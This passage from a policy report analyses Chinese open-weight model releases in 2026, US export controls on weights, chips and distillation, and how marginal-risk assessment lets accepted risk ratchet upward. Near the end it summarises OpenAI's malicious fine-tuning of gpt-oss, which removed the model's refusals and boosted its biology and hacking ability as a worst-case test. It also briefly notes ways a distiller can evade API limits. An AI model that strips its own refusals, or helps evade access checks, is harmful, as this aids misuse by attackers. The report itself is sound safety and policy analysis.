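The evidence that closure has already begun is weaker. According to 聯合新聞網's *DeepSeek和MiniMax 完成AI模型出海登記*, the state broadcaster's account Yuyuan Tantian insisted that the rules were meant to draw boundaries, and publicised the two registrations as proof that companies could still publish. Official media have an interest in reassuring foreign customers, but an analyst and a start-up founder who spoke to 财联社 also thought the route abroad had become clearer. The founder said smaller companies had held back because they had to guess the limits. Still, two registrations in the first week show only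 that the ministry was willing to allow those releases.

### What companies did by the end of November

DeepSeek made its internal software for running models fully open source on 20 October, four days after the announcement. The draft lists methods for running models faster among the restricted technologies. ChinaTalk points out that the exemption for public technology rewards companies that publish before the rules become final. This may have motivated DeepSeek, though it has often published such software before.

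Moonshot then released Kimi K3.1 Pro, the clearest case of a model above the size threshold becoming public after the announcement. The reports about registration predate this release, so they do not show whether Moonshot registered it. Tencent followed with Hy4. In late November, state-owned China Telecom published Xing4.1-Preview, a 285-billion-parameter model it trained on 8,192 Huawei chips, according to unwire.hk's *中國電信用華為晶片預訓練 Xing4.1-Preview 動用 8,192 顆* (2026). That model is far below the size threshold, but its release is hard to reconcile with a general policy of closure.

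Moonshot and Tencent have trimmed their models' cyber abilities and Alibaba has withheld Qwen4-Max, which suggests more caution. Ding and Anderson, reporting for Bloomberg, present these changes as following the proposed export ban on offensive cyber technology. The draft gives developers a reason to trim, because they could not publish a model that fell under the ban. It gives Alibaba less reason to withhold a flagship, since the ministry offers automatic approval for open releases. Alibaba may have wanted to avoid the uncertainty, or to charge for its best model.

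The timing of these changes does not establish their cause. Developers could have prepared for the rules before October, because the ministries began work on the revision in the first half of 2026 and consulted leading companies. Lawyers who compared the published draft with one from a few months earlier said it reflected several of the companies' concerns. Developers also had other reasons for caution. The security company CrowdStrike reported in October that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. In November, Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would become good enough to do real harm.

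Among the mixed cases between an open and a closed frontier, the draft most resembles the one in which the state licenses each release and approves by default. The draft was still a proposal at the start of December. Companies had to register their exports but still decided for themselves whether to publish, and Moonshot had just published a model that would need a licence under the draft.

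## Do US controls on exporting model weights still work if Chinese weights are free?

In January 2025, 21 months before Beijing drafted its licensing rules, the United States adopted a licence requirement for exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models, but never enforced it. In June 2026 it used an unpublished letter to restrict two Anthropic models far more severely. Free Chinese weights limit the effect of both measures, because a foreign customer who loses access to an American model can download a Chinese model that is some months older. Open releases weaken controls on chips and distillation less, because those controls take effect before a Chinese developer has a model to publish.

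### The 2025 control on weights

The control was part of the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued the rule. Most of it dealt with chips, but it also added entry 4E091 to the list of controlled items. This entry covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that BIS believed no model had yet reached, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025).

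A company needed a licence to send such weights to any country. BIS would normally approve exports to 18 listed allies and partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, and refuse them elsewhere. An American or allied company could store its own weights in most other countries without a licence if the data centre met strict security standards. The rule placed no new limits on API access, so a customer in Brazil could keep using an American model without receiving its weights.

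The rule also required an American licence for model weights trained anywhere in the world on chips subject to US export law. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) calls the scope of this provision "breathtaking" and questions whether BIS could enforce it abroad.

The US controls exempted open weights. US export regulations do not apply to published technology, so weights that a developer posts for anyone to download fall outside the licensing system. Requiring licences for open releases would force developers to check who was downloading the weights, which Just Security argues would destroy open access and do little to reduce foreign risks.

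Under the rule's second exemption, BIS did not control a closed model if a published model had been trained with more operations. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that the threshold could therefore rise as other developers released models. If someone published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would no longer need a licence.

A foreign developer could thus have loosened an American control by publishing a model trained with enough computation. But Chinese training runs up to October 2026 fell well short of 10²⁶ operations. Because BIS measured training operations rather than ability, it did not count the substitutes buyers already had, and even a Chinese model as capable as an American one would have left the threshold unchanged.

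Closed models built on published ones were also exempt unless the additional training was very large. ArentFox Schiff puts the limit at 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the operations used to train the most advanced open model, whichever was higher, while Mondaq gives lower figures. Under ArentFox Schiff's figures, a company could have trained Kimi's weights further, using more computing than any Chinese developer had used for a whole model, and exported the result without a licence.

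On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, Commerce announced that it planned to rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Pillsbury. Akin reports in *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* that BIS, Commerce's export control bureau, told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. A year later the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that Commerce should have submitted the non-enforcement announcement to Congress as a rule. The control on weights stayed in the regulations, unenforced, until 19 November 2026, when a new rule removed both the 4E091 entry and the provision on weights trained abroad, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

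### Foreign availability

An export control can fail because buyers have another supplier, and US law has long allowed for this. An item has foreign availability when buyers can actually get something of comparable quality from a foreign source, in quantities large enough to make the American control ineffective. The regulations contain a procedure for deciding this. A finding of foreign availability is a reason to lift a control, though the government can keep it on national security grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute, also states that controls applied by one country alone generally work less well on items widely available elsewhere.

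GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro easily meet most of this test. They come from foreign companies, anyone can download them, and the supply of copies is unlimited. Buyers without the hardware to run them can rent it or pay an independent host. The remaining criterion is comparable quality, and whether the models meet it depends on the task and on how long the buyer can wait.

A bank that wants to summarise contracts may need nothing better than an open model six months behind the frontier. If the US refuses a licence to export a closed model's weights to that bank, an American company loses a sale and the bank is barely worse off. But someone trying to break into a well-defended network may need an ability that only the newest closed models have, and a refusal would hinder them until an open model has it too.

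The lag caps this delay, just as it caps the effect of limits on Western releases. If the lag is six months, a one-month ban within that period delays the buyer by the full month, while a two-year or permanent ban delays the buyer by only six months. This assumes that the buyer can run the open model and that it is equivalent to the banned one.

### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence before making Fable 5 or Mythos 5 available to any foreign person. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers, including Americans.

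A second letter on 26 June exempted "certain trusted partners". Fable came back on 1 July with additional safeguards, while the limits on Mythos remained. None of this appeared in the Federal Register, where the government publishes its rules. According to the National Law Review, OpenAI agreed to let the government approve certain customers.

BIS had used private letters of this kind before. In April 2025 it told Nvidia the company needed a licence to sell H20 chips to China, and Nvidia took a charge of $5.5 billion. The only public record was Nvidia's filing for investors. A letter takes effect at once and needs no public comment, but other companies can't read it to work out whether they might receive one too.

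The order depended on treating access to a hosted model as an export. This is a large step, because the weights stay on the developer's computers and the customer receives only answers. BIS had not taken it in 2025. The Diffusion Rule, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), let approved data centres provide API access to models unless the United States put equivalent restrictions on computing at home.

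The June letter reportedly relied on the Export Control Reform Act and on controls over uses by foreign military intelligence services. Export rules can cover services as well as shipments. Bureau of Industry and Security guidance on AI training, for example, covers Americans who provide "support" to parties based in China. But the military-intelligence controls are a weak basis for excluding every foreigner, because most foreigners have no connection to those intelligence services.

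Four days after the order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which was about six months behind the frontier in overall ability. A foreign company that lost Fable could download GLM-5.2 within a week or go back to older American models, since the order covered only the two new ones. Most ordinary customers therefore faced only an interruption, but it gave them a reason to distrust American suppliers, as President Macron complained at the G7 summit that month. GLM-5.2 was a much poorer substitute for customers who wanted Mythos's cyber abilities.

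### Are the controls moot?

The argument that open models defeat controls on closed ones is older than the Diffusion Rule. In May 2024, when Commerce was first considering such controls, Josep Bori, an analyst at the research company GlobalData, told Verdict that the industry was moving towards open models and that access would be very hard to control. A Lawfare essay written shortly after the June order calls it a fallacy that the United States can stay ahead by denying its models to rivals.

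The argument that free Chinese weights undermine US export controls is largely right for ordinary business use. It is less convincing for the Chinese armed forces, the main target of American technology controls. Chinese developers hold the weights of their own models whether or not they publish them, so the Chinese state already has a substitute for American models. Publication gives that substitute to everyone else, including criminal groups, companies in third countries and hostile governments with no strong developer of their own.

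A control on closed models can still keep the newest abilities from these groups for a few months. In July, Kimi K3 never took over a target on ExploitBench, while the best closed models often did, so an attacker shut out of those models could not download an equivalent. By the end of August, GLM-5.3 had nearly caught up with Mythos Preview. A control on that ability was therefore useful for almost five months, and refusing access after that could not have made it useful again.

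Those are also the months when foreign defenders most need the model. A German software company could have used Mythos 5 to find flaws in its own products before an open model gave attackers the same ability. The June order denied such companies access until Commerce approved them, and the exemption for trusted partners came two weeks after the order. If officials take two of the five months to approve a company, it loses two-fifths of its head start. The value of an access control therefore depends on how quickly the government approves trustworthy foreign users.

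Protection against theft remains more useful. Someone who steals a closed model's weights gets the frontier model immediately and can run it without the operator's filters or monitoring. They can also publish the weights, which would give everyone the frontier model without the wait. Free Chinese weights make theft less valuable, since the thief could get a similar model by waiting, but they don't make it worthless. BIS noted in 2025 that anyone who stole weights could copy them and send them anywhere in the world instantly.

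The Diffusion Rule required a company storing controlled weights abroad to keep them on dedicated devices, limit how fast data could leave through every connection, and vet the data centre's staff. If someone could extract the weights through a connection within six months, the company had to replace that connection with a narrow, carefully reviewed interface. The rule of November 2026 removed the licence exception and the data centre authorisation that carried these requirements. Developers have their own reasons to guard their weights, but they no longer have to meet that federal standard to store them abroad.

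The security requirement was probably the wrong part to discard. It doesn't deprive any foreign customer of a model, and its value doesn't depend on what Chinese companies publish.

### Chips as an earlier point of control

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Before it can publish a model's weights, a Chinese developer needs a lot of computing power and may also benefit from the outputs of American models. The United States has some influence over both.

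US chip controls barred Chinese companies from buying the most advanced American chips, but until recently these companies could apparently rent time on them in data centres in countries such as Malaysia. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), these rentals made Southeast Asian countries some of the largest importers of the chips. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now maintains that its 2023 rules already prohibited such rentals, a position that surprised many of the companies involved.

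The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 explicitly covers renting. Suppliers need a licence if they know that advanced chips are going to a data centre that gives a company based in China, or in another country under a US arms embargo, access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. That is about the computing power of 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Linked data centres count together, so a company cannot stay below the limit by splitting one job among several. The rule also covers chips already installed if the data centre later starts serving such customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

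Under the limit, a Chinese company can rent enough computing power to serve customers or train smaller models, but too little to keep up with the frontier. Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. At 16 bits, the limit of 12 million units equals 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. At that speed, a training run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the size of China's largest so far, would take about ten months. Real training runs usually achieve less than half the theoretical speed, so it would take closer to two years. Training with 8-bit operations would halve these times.

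Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that BIS says the rule is meant to undermine the ability of companies from countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Commerce thinks the risk of diversion is higher.

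The control still has gaps. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will consider applications case by case, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), and the rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use. In January, BIS's separate *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) had moved some direct chip sales to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Washington thus eased licensing for some chip sales in the same year that it restricted renting. Chinese developers can also train on domestic chips, as China Telecom has done with Huawei's.

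The effects will also be slow, because the rule can't affect models that Chinese companies have already trained, and operators already serving Chinese customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. If the control works, the lag will be longer in 2027. That would make every other measure in this section more valuable, because closed American models would go longer without a downloadable equivalent.

### Distillation

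Distilling a closed model requires its answers to a very large number of prompts, but not its weights. A control on exporting weights therefore does not prevent distillation, and the Diffusion Rule would have allowed it to continue because the rule did not restrict API access.

If Chinese developers owe much of their progress to distilling American models, the foreign availability argument, that free Chinese substitutes make US controls pointless, is partly circular. Those substitutes are good partly because their developers had access to American models, so cutting off that access would make future substitutes worse. If distillation accounts for little of their progress, as several Chinese developers maintain, the same restriction would drive customers away from American companies and barely change how far Chinese models lag behind American ones. The public evidence doesn't settle how much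 distillation contributes.

Closed developers can make distillation harder without a new law. They can verify the identity of large customers, limit how many answers an account receives, close accounts that send suspiciously systematic prompts, and hide the intermediate reasoning that makes answers most useful for training. These steps may also hinder legitimate customers, because a company that tests a model on 100,000 examples can look much like a distiller. A determined distiller can get around them by spreading its prompts over many accounts or buying answers through a reseller.

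In the summer of 2026, some US officials suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation, according to Tech Policy Press. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that "open source is not open season on American IP" and said that sanctions were "on the table". Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) interprets the first remark as a complaint about trade rather than safety. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations responded with a letter opposing broad restrictions on open models, Lawfare reports.

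Sanctions would come too late to affect the models that prompted them, since the weights would already be public. They might deter the next attempt if the developer has foreign business to lose and if officials can prove that it trained its model on an American model's answers. This is difficult to prove because the trained model contains no reliable record of where those answers came from. The best evidence would be the American developer's own account logs, and sanctions based on those would rely on evidence from a competitor of the accused.

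The June order would have blocked some distillation of Fable and Mythos, but crudely, because it treated a hospital in Canada the same way as a laboratory in Beijing. A narrower rule, borrowing from the November chip rule, could require API providers to check the ownership only of customers above a certain volume, since distillation takes many prompts. Before November, the National Law Review suggested that BIS might regulate access to models and perhaps their outputs, but the November rule concentrates on chips and data centres.

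### If Chinese developers stop publishing

In the closed case, controls on American models would regain some of their force, though the effect would differ from one group to another.

| Who is refused the American model | Alternative if Chinese weights stay free | Alternative if Chinese developers withhold them |
|---|---|---|
| A business in a third country | A recent Chinese model, on its own machines or through a service | A recent Chinese model, only through a service |
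| A criminal group | A recent Chinese model with its refusals removed | An ageing download, or a service that can close its account |
| Chinese developers and armed forces | Chinese models, published or not | The same models |

China's draft rules would let companies sell API access abroad without a licence, so most businesses refused an American model could still turn to Alibaba. But criminals could no longer download new Chinese models. If the best open model is six months behind the best closed American model when Chinese companies stop publishing weights, and nobody else, including Western developers, publishes a better one, it will be 18 months behind a year later. Controlling access to the American model would then deny an attacker 18 months of progress.

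Chip controls would also matter more if Chinese labs closed their models. A foreign company that downloads Kimi supplies its own computing power, so the model can spread without Moonshot needing more chips. If Moonshot kept its weights private, it would have to supply the computing power for every foreign customer, either in China, where advanced chips are scarce, or in rented data centres that now fall under the November rule. The United States could therefore limit how many customers closed Chinese models serve, which it cannot do in the same way with open ones.

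Theft would also do more damage if Chinese companies stopped publishing their weights. While they publish, leaking a stolen American model moves the public frontier forward by however far Chinese open models lag behind it. After they stop, that gap would grow each month, and a leak would move the frontier further. The security requirements that disappeared with the Diffusion Rule would be worth restoring first, and BIS could do so without reviving the licence requirement for allies.

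If Washington brought back a control on weights, it would need a different threshold. The old one counted training operations, so it would have missed the efficient Chinese models that determine what buyers can get elsewhere. Under the provision on foreign-trained weights, a Chinese company that used American chips to train a model above the threshold would have needed a US licence to export it as a closed model, but not if it published the weights. That would have rewarded companies for publishing weights, which is the wrong incentive if the government is worried about misuse.

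## How can a foreign release raise the risk that Western developers accept?

When Western developers decide whether to publish a model's weights, they often ask what the release would add to what people can already download. By that test, a capable Chinese release makes the next Western release more acceptable, even though the Western model is no less dangerous. If developers repeat the comparison after every foreign release, the risk they accept can keep rising, and nothing in the method brings it down again, a process called a ratchet.

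### Marginal risk

The comparison measures marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people can already do. Let B stand for all the models and tools people can already use, and R(B) for the expected harm from their misuse over some period. The marginal risk of releasing a model *m* is then

Δ(m | B) = R(B + m) − R(B)

Suppose expected harm is 100 units, and the first downloadable model that can build working browser attacks would raise it to 130. If a Chinese company releases that first model, its marginal risk is 30. A Western model with the same ability then has a marginal risk of about zero, because attackers already have what they need. If the Western company had released first, the figures would be reversed. Marginal risk therefore depends on the order of release as well as on the model, and a developer can lower its model's marginal risk by waiting for another company to release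 first.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turned the idea into a method for assessing misuse. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the method's six steps. The assessor specifies a threat, then estimates the existing risk and defences in a world without open models. The assessor then gathers evidence of what publishing the weights would add, estimates how hard that addition would be to defend against, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed earlier work on threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, and found too little research to establish how much open models added.

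The US government took the same approach in July 2024. An executive order had required a study of open weights from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the part of the Commerce Department that advises the president on communications policy. In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), NTIA concluded that the government should not restrict open weights, according to Akin Gump's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). But NTIA also conceded that "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult", as quoted in Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024). It advised the government to keep measuring the lag between closed and open models and to keep the option of restricting open weights, according to the Benton Institute's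 *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*.

Neither approach has to make accepted risk ratchet up with each open release. Kapoor and colleagues' steps start from a world without open models, and NTIA asked what open weights add to the general risks of AI. From those starting points, earlier open releases would not make the next one more acceptable, however many there were. Accepted risk can rise with each release when assessors include earlier open models in the baseline. Kapoor and colleagues compare open models with "pre-existing technologies", which could include any open model published before the one being assessed.

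### How the ratchet works

Suppose a Western developer decides in January not to publish a model because attackers have nothing as capable. In March, a Chinese company publishes weights with nearly the same ability. The Western developer reassesses, finds that its own model would now add little, and publishes it in April. This model is slightly better than the Chinese one in some respects, so it slightly raises the capability available to attackers. The next developer to make an assessment, in China or elsewhere, compares its model with this higher baseline. Published weights stay in the baseline even if their developers never publish again.

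Risk can keep growing even when each release decision is reasonable on its own. Suppose every developer may publish any model that raises the current risk by at most 5%. If the risk starts at 100, the first release can raise it to 105, and the second can add 5% of 105, bringing it to 110.25. Ten releases that each use the full allowance raise the risk by about 63%, to 163 (100 × 1.05¹⁰). If five companies published two of these models each, every company could truthfully report that none of its releases added more than 5%.

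The result depends on what the 5% refers to:

| Rule for each release | Highest possible risk after ten releases, starting from 100 |
|---|---|
| Adds at most 5% to the risk at the time | 163 |
| Adds at most 5% of the original risk | 150 |
| Leaves total risk at most 5% above the original | 105 |

Each assessment of marginal risk starts where the previous one ended, so the marginal risks add up to the total increase. The ratchet in accepted risk goes unnoticed only when nobody tracks that total.

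The example assumes that every release adds as much risk as allowed and that defences stay the same. If each release added only 1%, total risk after ten releases would be about 10% higher, and repairs to vulnerable software could offset some of that increase.

But real assessors cannot measure differences of 5%. Estimates of how far GLM-5.2 trails the frontier differ by a factor of two, and there is no agreed unit of risk. An assessor who finds "no measurable difference" between two models may have accepted added risk that was too small to detect. Even a developer whose policy is to add no risk therefore tolerates some in practice.

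### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous ability. A model at the High level needs strong safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. Under the section on marginal risk, OpenAI may "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require in that capability area" if it can "rigorously confirm" that a rival has released a model at either level without comparable safeguards.

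OpenAI attaches three conditions to such a change. It must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards "more protective" than the rival's. OpenAI put the clause more bluntly when it announced the policy in April 2025, writing "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported that this line drew criticism.

The clause changes what OpenAI must do about a dangerous model, but not the definition of one. A model reaches the High level for biology if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in making a known biological or chemical weapon than the tools available in 2021. A Chinese release in 2026 can't change that baseline, but it can give OpenAI a reason to require weaker safeguards for a model that is still rated High.

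The requirement to stay more protective than the rival does little when the rival has published its weights. Nobody monitors a downloaded model or closes its users' accounts, so almost any safeguard would be more protective. The condition on overall risk is more demanding, but it is another test of added risk, and OpenAI could pass it again after each foreign release. The requirement to confirm the rival's release is more useful because it stops OpenAI from arguing that a Chinese company will soon publish something similar.

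Rivals can also affect OpenAI's ordinary decisions. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers "the baseline risk from other deployments", including the safeguards other companies use. The three conditions do not apply to this step, though OpenAI promises to disclose any context that was decisive in deploying a model.

OpenAI's framework lists publishing weights among the changes that can require a new assessment. OpenAI also wants testers to fine-tune a model if its weights will be released, as the company did with its gpt-oss models in 2025. The framework lists three protections against malicious users: reliable refusals, monitoring of use, and access limited to trusted people. Only the refusals remain once the weights are published, and users can often remove them. OpenAI would therefore struggle to meet its normal standard if it published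 the weights of a High model, and a comparable foreign release would be the obvious reason to lower that standard.

This clause may not last. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising its framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the existing framework to rate Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

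A second OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company complies with Californian law and the EU's code of practice. It uses fixed capability tiers and the same 2021 baseline for biology. Its rules for accepting a risk include no adjustment for rivals, and OpenAI does not deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds the acceptable level. However, the company may consider "insights from other deployed models" when it estimates that risk.

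### Anthropic's version

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to keep the absolute risk from its own models acceptable, whatever its competitors did. In its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, Anthropic argues that if a careful company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It now separates its own plans from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

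Under this policy, Anthropic may defend a decision to go ahead partly by arguing that its models add little to "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If it does so while judging the industry-wide risk to be high, it must publish a comparison of its models and safeguards with those of competitors, how the comparison affected its decision, any benefits of continuing, and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report.

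Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the total. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* observes that the company's risk reports therefore cover both overall and marginal risk. This addresses a weakness of the marginal test by showing readers the overall risk as well as how much the latest model adds, but it doesn't limit how high the overall risk can go.

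Other parts of the policy do set limits. Anthropic commits to keeping its protections against basic chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as they are now. If all competitors with models that can automate AI research can show that they have contained catastrophic risk, Anthropic will also match or exceed their standards, and delay its own models until it does.

Under a different commitment, if Anthropic alone has such a model or is about to, it will delay development or deployment until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. This commitment ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so a Chinese developer could end it by closing the gap.

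Anthropic's argument about pausing is less persuasive when applied to open weights. A company that stops training falls behind and may lose its influence over how others develop AI, but one that only withholds its weights stays at the frontier because it can keep training, selling access and doing safety research. It may still lose users who want downloadable models, which is the concern behind the ceding-ground argument that US limits on open releases only hand users and influence to China.

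### The EU's treatment of similar models

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and companies can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) has a separate chapter on safety and security, which the European Commission says concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models.

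Companies that sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must have independent evaluators test their models. They can claim an exemption for a model that is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply, according to the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The comparison relies partly on benchmark results. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* says companies can also be exempt from publishing summaries of their safety documents for models that are "similarly safe or safer".

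This resembles the ratchet, because approval of one model makes approval of the next easier. But the earlier model must comply with the code, so a European or American company cannot cite a Chinese model, however capable, if its developer posted the weights online without complying. The exemptions also reduce testing and publication without changing how much risk is acceptable. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, companies still weigh a model's risks against criteria they set in advance, though they must also take wider developments in AI into account.

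Small differences in risk could still add up if a model exempted for its similarity to a reference model could then serve as the reference for another. Model B might be slightly riskier than model A, and model C slightly riskier than model B, with each difference too small to matter on its own. Requiring every reference model to have passed a full independent evaluation would prevent this.

The AI Act has a more important moving reference point. In a statement published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chairs who led the drafting of the code explain that systemic risk mainly concerns abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. As the frontier advances, a model could fall out of that category without becoming less dangerous. The Act also presumes systemic risk when training a model took more than 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that doesn't change when rivals release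 better models. Chinese open models trail the American frontier, so they would rarely advance it.

### When the foreign model is a real substitute

Suppose five Chinese releases each raise the risk by 5%, and five Western releases only match them. The risk ends up 28% higher. The Western companies accepted more risk than before, but they caused none of the increase, and withholding their models would not have prevented it. The marginal argument is sound in this case, and a government that blocked the Western releases would impose a burden without improving safety.

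A foreign model counts as a substitute, though, only if it matches the Western model's test scores and attackers can obtain, run and adapt it at a similar cost, with no greater chance of being caught. A closed model usually doesn't qualify, because its operator can refuse requests and close accounts. An American company therefore can't justify publishing a model's weights by arguing that it already sells access to the model.

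*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats the added risk as minimal when an open model only replicates abilities that are already "cheap and accessible elsewhere". That condition is sensible, but according to the paper, most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with what is already available. The paper also recommends the most intensive testing for open models that exceed the closed frontier. That threshold would be too high, because an open model that only equals the best closed one would give attackers an ability months before they could otherwise download it, and without the closed model operator's filters.

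A model's size also affects how many people can misuse it. Few people can run a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro on their own machines. If a Western company published an equally capable model that ran on one workstation, the two would get the same scores, but many more people could misuse the Western one in private. Better instructions, ready-made fine-tuning tools and an active user community would have a similar effect. These features also make an open model more useful to legitimate users, so a developer competing with China has good reason to add them.

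A Western model can also be stronger than a foreign one in one dangerous field, even if the two are equal overall. Moonshot says it reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's cyber abilities. If a Western company released a model with the same general ability but left its cyber abilities intact, an assessor who compared only overall scores would find no added risk. The release could still give attackers the cyber abilities Moonshot tried to withhold.

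The comparison can also become outdated after release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* uses DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, as an example. If users can get around such a model's refusals, its better reasoning makes misuse more practical, and fine-tuning can weaken its protections further. The paper proposes a new evaluation after specified changes. Since nobody can recall published weights, it could only warn defenders and inform the next decision.

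### Stopping the ratchet

A fixed ceiling would stop the ratchet most directly. The developer or government names an ability, such as building complete attacks on well-protected systems, and forbids publication of any model that has it, whatever other countries release. The ceiling has to apply to the model itself, because if it applied to the total risk in the world, one dangerous Chinese release could use up the allowance and block even harmless Western models.

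A ceiling on the risk that Western developers accept is harder to justify once a real substitute is public, because the developers then lose users without hindering attackers. It is more useful where there is only weak evidence that a foreign model is a substitute, as with biological weapons, where little is known about how far Chinese models lag.

A frozen baseline compares every new model with the tools available on a fixed date. OpenAI uses 2021 for biology. Its criteria for choosing which dangers to track also require a harm that people couldn't cause using existing tools without frontier AI. Anthropic suggests comparing against a world with only the best models of 2023 when judging whether a model could replace scarce experts on new biological or chemical weapons. With a frozen baseline, a foreign release can't make a Western model appear less dangerous. But the baseline doesn't measure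 how much good withholding the model would do, and it offers little protection if the developer can still relax the safeguards, as OpenAI's clause allows.

Assessors can also compare models one ability at a time and require that a new model not exceed existing downloadable models in any dangerous ability. They would have to test both the new and existing models after fine-tuning, because a capable attacker would fine-tune them. This would catch the Western model with the stronger cyber skills, but it could miss a dangerous combination. If one existing model leads in cyberattacks and another in biology, a new model that matches each in its area would be the first to offer both abilities together. Small differences within the measurement error could also add up.

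A running total would account for those small differences. A public body such as CAISI could test each major open release, Chinese or Western, against the same fixed baseline and publish the result. Developers proposing a release would then report both what the model adds beyond those already available to download and how far it exceeds the fixed baseline. The first figure would indicate whether withholding the model would help, and the second would show how far the accepted risk has risen.

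A developer that cites a foreign model should have to show, before publishing, that the foreign model is a real substitute for each dangerous ability, at similar cost and on similar hardware. A similar score on a general index would not be enough.

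## Have Western developers and governments loosened their limits?

In July 2025 the US government began to promote open weights. A month later OpenAI released its first open-weight language models since 2019, and in October 2026 Meta opened a version of a model it had earlier withheld for safety reasons. Each change followed strong Chinese releases, which is what we would expect if foreign releases lead Western developers to accept more and more risk.

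But the timing also fits two other explanations. Companies may have published weights because they were losing users to Chinese rivals, or because politicians wanted American models to compete. In a clear case of the ratchet, a developer would consider a model too dangerous to publish until similar foreign weights appeared. None of the cases below clearly fits, although OpenAI did count Chinese models as one reason for its release, and there is too little public evidence on Meta to rule out the ratchet there.

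### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in two sizes in August 2025, its researchers tested how dangerous the larger model could become if someone retrained it for harm. Developers of earlier open models had usually reported how often their models refused unsafe requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls that measure inadequate because a determined attacker will alter the model before using it.

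OpenAI's researchers call their method malicious fine-tuning. They first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, which brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero and left its general abilities intact. They then trained it to do as well as possible on biology tasks, with access to a web browser, and on puzzles from hacking competitions. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and at least a million dollars' worth of computing who could not build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI did not release the altered weights.

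The researchers compared the result with three Chinese open-weight models (DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had rated o3 below High, the level at which its *Preparedness Framework* requires strong safeguards.

| Test | Altered gpt-oss against Chinese open models | Against o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge relevant to biological threats | About level with Kimi K2 | One point better |
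| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Slightly better than R1-0528 | Worse |
| Long written answers on biological threats | No clear difference from any of the three | Worse |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Clearly better than all three | Worse |
| Four outside tests by SecureBio, a non-profit | 3 to 5 points better than R1-0528 with browsing | About level |
| Hacking puzzles and simulated networks | Not compared | No better |

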